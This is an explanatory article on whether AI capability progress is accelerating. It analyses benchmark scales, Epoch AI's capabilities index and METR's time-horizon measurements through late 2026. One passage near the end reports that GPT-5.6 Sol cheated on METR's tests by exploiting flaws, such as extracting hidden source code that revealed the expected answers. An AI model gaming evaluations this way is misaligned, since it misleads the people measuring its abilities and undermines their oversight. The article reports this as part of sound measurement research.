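# Whether AI capability progress is accelerating, and which sectors it is expected to transform

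## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

AI progress is the improvement over time in what artificial intelligence systems can do. Since about 2020, most of it has come from large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, program, solve problems and operate software. There is now little dispute that this progress is fast, but it is harder to establish whether it is speeding up. The answer matters for predicting which parts of the economy AI will change, and how soon.

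Capability here means what a system can do under test, not how widely or profitably people use it. A frontier model is one at or near the best performance available at its release. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024. The estimated level of a human expert is 89.8%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when several strong models score within a few points of each other near the top, because they can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

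Training compute is the calculation used to make a model, and inference compute is the calculation used to run it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute through better methods. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, so a developer that quadruples its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 conference paper, found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

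In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Getting models to write out their steps was already common, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that training them specifically to reason was newer. The term "reasoning model" is slightly imprecise, because developers also began to use more inference compute on each question at around the same time.

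### Rate, acceleration and five shapes

Let y(t) be the best score that any released model has reached by date t. The rate of progress is the first derivative, y′(t), and acceleration is the second derivative, y″(t). If scores are recorded at equal time intervals, the gaps between successive scores give the rate, and the change from one gap to the next gives the acceleration. For example, progress is steady if the scores are 10, 20 and 30, but it accelerates if they are 10, 20 and 40, because the gap grows from 10 to 20.

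People use "accelerating" for several patterns that have very different consequences. Here are five, with an invented score for each at yearly intervals.

| Shape | Formula | Score in years 0 to 5 | Where it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | y = 10 + 10t | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | Nowhere |
| One-time jump | The same line, 20 points higher from year 3 | 10, 20, 30, 60, 70, 80 | Only at the jump |
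| Change to a steeper line | Slope of 10 until year 2, then 20 | 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 | Only at the bend |
| Continuing upward curvature | y = 10 + 2t² | 10, 12, 18, 28, 42, 60 | Throughout |
| Divergence at a finite date | y = 60 / (6 − t) | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | Throughout, without limit as year 6 approaches |

After a one-time jump, a forecaster who had extended the old line stays wrong by 20 points. After a change of slope, the error grows from 10 points in year 3 to 30 in year 5. Exponential growth is a form of continuing curvature with a constant doubling time. In the last row, the doubling time shrinks. Going from 10 to 20 takes three years, from 20 to 40 takes eighteen months, and from 40 to 80 takes nine months. This curve reaches infinity in year 6, which no real quantity can do, so a trend that fits it well must break before then.

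If progress shifts from one steady rate to a faster one, it has accelerated but is no longer accelerating. Epoch AI reports roughly this pattern for its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models have gained 14, each at a steady rate.

Telling these growth patterns apart takes a lot of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and several of the upward-bending ones predicted the capabilities of later models about equally well. A series of separate jumps can also look like a smooth curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, so apparently exponential growth depends on continued breakthroughs.

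### One record, two scales

Suppose the best models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour, and then, at equal intervals, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress accelerates. In base-2 logarithms, the same series is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so progress is steady. To accelerate in logarithms as well, the lengths would have to grow by a larger factor each time, for instance 1, 2, 8 and 64 hours, with logarithms of 0, 1, 3 and 6. Lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours grow steadily in hours but slow down in logarithms. People can therefore agree that a trend is exponential but disagree about whether it is accelerating.

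The general rule comes from calculus. Let z = f(y) be a new scale, where f always rises with y. Then

z′ = f′(y) · y′

z″ = f′(y) · y″ + f″(y) · (y′)²

The first line implies that a model that is better on one scale is also better on the other. The second line has an extra term that depends on how the new scale curves relative to the old one. If y rises at a constant rate, y″ is zero and the sign of z″ depends on f alone. Only a straight-line conversion, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, always preserves the sign of the acceleration.

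Sharp breaks are hardier than gradual curves. If y′ suddenly doubles on some date, z′ doubles on that date too, for any smooth f. A smooth change of scale can create or remove curvature, but it can't create or remove a kink. (In practice there may be only a dozen or so record-setting models to plot, and a gentle curve through a dozen noisy points can look a lot like a kink.)

Percentage scores can make steady progress look like acceleration or a slowdown. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so a 50% score means even odds and a 90% score means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a model's ability, measured as the natural logarithm of these odds, rises by exactly one unit a year from −3 to 3. Its score would go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain would start at 7 points, rise to 23, and fall back to 7, so progress would seem to accelerate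 over the first three years and slow over the last three.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* fits a curve to its scores from October 2024 to July 2026 in which the odds of success multiply by about 5.8 each year. At that constant pace, a score of 15% becomes 50% after one year, 85% after two and 97% after three, so the yearly gain falls from 35 percentage points in the second year to 12 in the third.

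Nor do all benchmarks stretch ability in the same way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

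### Lewis's argument that no scale will do

All this leaves open the possibility that one of the scales is the right one. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay from August, argues that none of them is. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, one needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius work like this for temperature. To say that a model is "ten times better", one needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. (2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.)

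Lewis identifies two links between a test score and the real ability people care about. One connects the score to the trait being tested, and the other connects that trait to the ability. Loose links are enough for a ranking. If Ann answers six maths questions out of ten and Ben answers four, Ann is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. The size of a gap in scores reflects the size of the gap in ability only if both links are close to lawlike. This is true of sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, but not of football, musicianship or most other skills worth having.

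Benchmarks fail this test, and choosing better questions would not obviously fix the problem. Nearly all of an autopilot's value lies in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, while a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even with a low hit rate. Chess-style ratings give a true scale of winning odds, which works for chess because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming. The ECI's formula defines equal steps on its scale as equal, and it assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark.

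The time horizon looks more promising because hours have a true zero. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known figures. But Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to hours, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that at the stricter 80% success rate, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Still, steady exponential growth produces this odd result, since anything that doubles every six months gains more in its latest seven months than in all its earlier history.

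Lewis also suggests why the horizon grows exponentially. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will manage exponentially longer tasks. In that case, the exponential comes from how long tasks take people, not from AI. A reader of the essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, replied on the forum LessWrong that taking the logarithm of the horizon gives a straight line. That's true, but it doesn't settle whether hours or their logarithm is the better measure of capability.

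The Opus comparison rests on an intuition about which advances were big, and someone who cares only about how long a job they can hand over might be comfortable accepting its conclusion. Lewis agrees that some scales are better than others, since capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in its 250th power. But Lewis argues that a scale can't support statements about curvature just because it is less absurd than the alternatives, and that seems right. Even rankings can fail when people are compared with models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite, so *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four.

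### Hours and money

One reply is that some units are meaningful without a hidden "true capability" behind them. Lizka Vaintrob's earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, makes much the same complaint about benchmark scores but is less critical of what it calls natural metrics, such as time horizons, the profits AI agents earn, and the speed-up people get from AI help. An hour of work means something outside the test, so a curve in hours directly answers a question about hours.

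Task lengths depend on which people are timed. A more skilled group would finish a two-hour task in one hour. If every length changes by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, so this problem weakens claims about levels ("AI can now do a day's work") more than claims about trends. The difference between tidy test tasks and real jobs is a bigger problem. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025–26, while METR's own studies of software engineers put the effect of AI on their output anywhere from −20% to +20%, with many caveats.

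Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable it is. Money also lags behind capability, and measuring in dollars doesn't settle whether growth is accelerating, because revenue that doubles every year accelerates in dollars but grows at a steady percentage rate. Even when the unit is meaningful, extending a trend can mislead. One commenter on the essay observed that if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would be earning as much as the rest of the world economy combined in about three years.

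### When several scales bend together

A better reply, I would have thought for anyone worried about units, is to look for agreement.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. If each scale is distorted in its own way, there is no reason for both to bend at about the same time. Much of Lewis's complaint doesn't apply to this kind of evidence, because a smooth change of scale can't produce a kink, and seeing that two trends bend in the same year doesn't require equal intervals.

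It does require the two scales to be independent. The same LessWrong discussion cites a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and time horizons, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. This correlation is a good reason to think that both track something real, but also a reason not to count them as independent evidence. Vaintrob's post suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about 3 data points.

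Lewis goes further and proposes that the two scales share one artefact. A scale can create a kink in a trend only if its makeup changes abruptly, and Lewis finds such a change in each. The ECI gained many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis estimates that these separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do. In METR's suite, roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The trend bends at about the point where models finish with the short tasks and start on the longer ones.

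Longer tasks plausibly magnify small gains. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of 20 such steps, all of which have to succeed, rises from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as soon as models reached the longer tasks. In Lewis's words, both measures may simply "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

The evidence for Lewis's explanation is suggestive at best. Epoch AI's April report found acceleration on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which is a single benchmark and so doesn't join older tests to newer ones. Lewis's explanation would account for this exception, but so would Epoch AI's, which is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis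 calls the case far from conclusive, since benchmarks could have become sharper while models really did improve faster. Refitting the index on older or newer benchmarks alone might help, but Lewis did not try it because removing data from an already sparse set could also hide a real acceleration. For now, the evidence for a 2024 acceleration is stronger for maths and programming tests than for capability in general.

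Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so it doesn't rely on exam questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes it as a common measure for the industry. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. A surplus of reasoning tests can't explain that, but this is a separate acceleration, almost two years after the one in 2024, and doesn't confirm it. Pretraining loss could hardly have captured much of the 2024 gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

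### Fast, faster than expected, and accelerating

Progress is fast when capability (y) is rising quickly, so that y′ is large. It is faster than expected when y exceeds a forecast, and it is accelerating when the rate of improvement is itself increasing on a stated scale, so that y″ is positive. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, for example, compares models with METR's projection that task lengths double every seven months. Several models of 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their projected lengths one to three months early. That alone doesn't show acceleration, because models improving at the projected pace would always be early if the projection started slightly too low. A growing lead would show that they were improving faster than projected. If the lead grew from one month to three over a year,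 models would have made fourteen months of projected progress in twelve, doubling their task lengths every six months instead of every seven. Even then, progress would have accelerated on the logarithmic scale only if the doubling time used to be longer than six months.

Progress that exceeds a forecast is better evidence of acceleration when the forecast only extended the past trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the trend in its own index and found that a forecast made in September 2024, the month the first reasoning models were released, would have slightly underestimated later progress.

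## Combined benchmark scores and the speed-up of 2024

Hardly any single benchmark works for long enough to show whether progress has sped up over several years. A benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero because it is too hard for them, or near 100% because it is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

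Some benchmark scores rose faster than that in 2026. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September, gives its score as 98%.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the organisation ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%, according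 to Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and compresses long histories. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the high score to the harness, the software around the model. That goes too far, since the standard score alone rose by more than 60 points in six months.

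Still, these numbers can't show the rate of progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points on one setup and by 0.1 on the other. The second gain was small because the score had no room left to rise, not because progress slowed.

### Joining many tests into one scale

School examiners have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the results. The ECI's formula comes from this theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions and average scores in place of chances of success. In the theory's usual notation, the chance of success is

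P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is the slope and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Suppose that model A scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while model B scores 88% and 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A scores 50% on that test, so its ability is 0. B's ability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. B scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must also be 2. A scores 5% on the hard test, so a(0 − 2) must be about −3, and the test's slope, a, is about 1.5.

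A third model, C, takes only the hard test and scores 95%. Solving 1.5(θ − 2) = 3 gives C an ability of 4, so C is as far above B as B is above A. C should score 98% on the easy test. On that test alone, progress would seem to have slowed sharply, from a gain of 38 points to a gain of 10.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that leave the smallest errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

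Giving each model a single combined score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order. For tests from different categories, the median was 0.68. There are exceptions, such as Claude models, which did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

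### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend between them, and chose the date that fitted best, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

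The bent line beat a single straight line in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a similar method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the paper's threshold of 2. A method with that many false alarms can show researchers where to look, but it can't establish much by itself. It also assumes that the trend bends only once, and the first analysis did not try a smooth curve as an alternative.

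### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from individual questions on several maths benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
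- a straight line with at most one bend
- a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

Because the time horizon was already in logarithms, an exponential there means growth in hours that is faster than exponential.

Epoch AI then tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later models. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve, predicted the remaining scores, and so on. The main score was the average error over the next six months. A flexible curve can always fit the earlier data closely, but that alone doesn't lower this error.

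Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, gave the best predictions across the three measures that showed acceleration (all but WeirdML). The reasoning models started higher and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as the non-reasoning models.

This may also explain why the earlier analysis put the bend before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. That analysis forced its two lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it would cross the other line in about February 2024. An analysis that forces the lines to meet can therefore show a jump in September as a bend in the spring.

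### Why several curves fit equally well

The two lines only slightly outperformed the upward-bending curves, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the record is 130, 140 and 154 in three successive years. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass exactly through those points, and they then predict the following.

| Curve | 6 months later | 1 year later | 3 years later | 5 years later |
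|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 162.5 | 172 | 220 | 284 |
| Exponential | 163.0 | 174 | 239 | 369 |
| Hyperbola | 163.3 | 175 | 280 | Infinite |

At six months, the horizon Epoch AI used for its main comparison, the predictions differ by less than one point. The uncertainty about a single model's score is several times larger. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The data can therefore rule out a straight line long before they can distinguish a quadratic from a curve that reaches infinity in five years, so the April study is not evidence for an exponential or a coming singularity.

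### Weaknesses in the evidence

The study has few data points, especially for the years before the change. In the September update, the line for non-reasoning models is based on ten models and starts with GPT-4, whose score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. If the index overrates GPT-4, the old pace was faster than it looks and the speed-up was smaller. The estimate also depends on the starting point. The first analysis included models from before GPT-4 and found an old pace of 8 points a year, against 6 in the update. As a result, the pace slightly less than doubled in the first analysis but slightly more than doubled in the update.

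More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If developers improve their models by 10 points a year but release only one model a year, the best public model is on average six months old and trails their latest work by 5 points. With monthly releases, it trails by less than half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the best public score by almost 5 points, even if developers improved their models no faster than before.

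Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and comparing predictions day by day, so that busy periods did not count for more than quiet ones, and its main conclusions held. This kind of catching up also happens only once, so it could hardly keep a line steep for almost two years.

The study's subject matter is a harder limit to get around. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of maths and programming. A computer can check the answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have also deliberately worked on them. The study provides very little evidence about writing, judgement or anything else that is hard to mark.

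Epoch AI publishes separate maths and software scores alongside its general index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software when it first entered the index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But these scores can't show which subject has sped up more. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each subject to match the general index, so they all seem to improve at the same rate.

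A single straight line, with no speed-up, best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. WeirdML is a programming test, so its subject can't explain the difference from other benchmarks. Epoch AI points to the test's tight limits on attempts and tools. If that explanation is right, part of the speed-up on other benchmarks probably comes from models learning to use attempts and tools better. That is a real gain in capability, but a narrower one than "AI is improving twice as fast" suggests.

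However, the counter-evidence is weak. The record from before the change is short, and the first prediction starts from January 2025, when reasoning models were already out, so a speed-up in late 2024 could easily go unnoticed.

Finally, the scores change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new models and benchmarks arrive. In the data for its first analysis, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts like this hardly affect a slope of 14 points a year, but they can change which model holds the record. Scores at the top of the scale are the least settled, because the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of a new benchmark when few models do well on it, and the estimate changes as better models come out.

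### Does the line still fit?

The September update fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record by June 2026. None of them is much more than 2 points from the line. The table compares six of these models, plus GPT-6 Astra, with the line.

| Model | Released | ECI | Value of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
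| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

GPT-6 Astra is the most informative row, because Epoch AI fitted the line without it. No public model had beaten Fable 5 over the summer, and by the end of August the record was 2.5 points below the line. GPT-6 Astra then landed within a point of it. (Refitting may have helped a little, since GPT-5.6 Sol went from 161 to 162 at about the same time.)

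*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index by November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses a different combined index and ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The ECI trend line passes 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 165 to 174, so a model could beat GPT-6 Astra's first score by as much as 8 points and still be on trend.

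The faster pace that began in 2024 has held for public models, with no sign of a second change through September 2026. This is limited evidence against a recent acceleration, because even if the pace had doubled again in June 2026, the record score would have reached only about 174.5 by mid-November, at the edge of the range expected without that doubling.

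## How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures models in hours of human work instead of index points, and it has become some of the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential. METR has twice raised its headline estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing.

### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy testing tool run 30 times faster.

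The researchers first paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

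Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and for tasks with partial scores, the pass mark was based on human performance.

Next, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one behind the ECI, but task difficulty comes from human timings rather than the models' own results.

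The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has a 95% chance of finishing a ten-minute task, an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 25-hour task.

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, an increase of almost twelve doublings.

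### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

A five-hour time horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, however many a model solves. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix exposes the next problem.

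The 50% is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore be a waste of time.

The people METR times are also new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on some of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

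The figure applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### From seven months to under four

A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. METR's three main estimates convert as follows.

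| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7 times |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The latest figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats it from a report in The Information.

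Each row of the table covers a different period and a different set of tasks, so the steady acceleration it seems to show may partly reflect the change in tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, gives doubling times for both the old and the new tasks, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks.

| Models from | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
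|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top right figure relies on old estimates for those.)

With the tasks held fixed, the doubling time is shorter for later models, which is evidence of acceleration on a logarithmic scale. But changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time by about a fifth over the same period. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is the shortest of the three headline numbers, but it is longer than the 89 days METR had already estimated for models since 2024. So it does not show that progress sped up again in 2026.

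*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, estimated that the length of task AI can finish was growing about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growth was still about 10 times a year by November 2026, which counts against an early slowdown.

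Part of the earlier speed-up may come from METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty is almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour by early 2025, so frontier models were crossing the flat range around the time the acceleration began.

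The easy stretch can't explain the pace since April 2025, because all of the growth since then came well past it. METR first measured o3 that month, and its revised horizon for the model is about two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. That is 2.6 doublings in ten months, or one every four months. The estimate is rough because it rests on two models, and some of the gain may reflect higher spending on each attempt, but it is much closer to the recent figure than to a doubling time of seven months.

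### A test running out of long tasks

The estimates became less certain as models improved. In the January revision, o3's 95% interval ran from 74 to 201 minutes, so the upper bound was 2.7 times the lower bound. That ratio was 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the result was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is proportionally narrower, but the measurement isn't better, because METR calculates its intervals by resampling its existing tasks, which can't make up for the long tasks it lacks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

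The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When a model succeeds at nearly everything shorter, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of failures on tasks whose lengths are mostly estimates. Adding long tasks takes a lot of labor, since timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three weeks of work in total, even if they all succeed.

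Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it in March cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) wrote in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

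When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. In those runs, the model had exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to the report Faisal relays, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This fits the older results reasonably well, because a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra.

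### Tasks that need judgement

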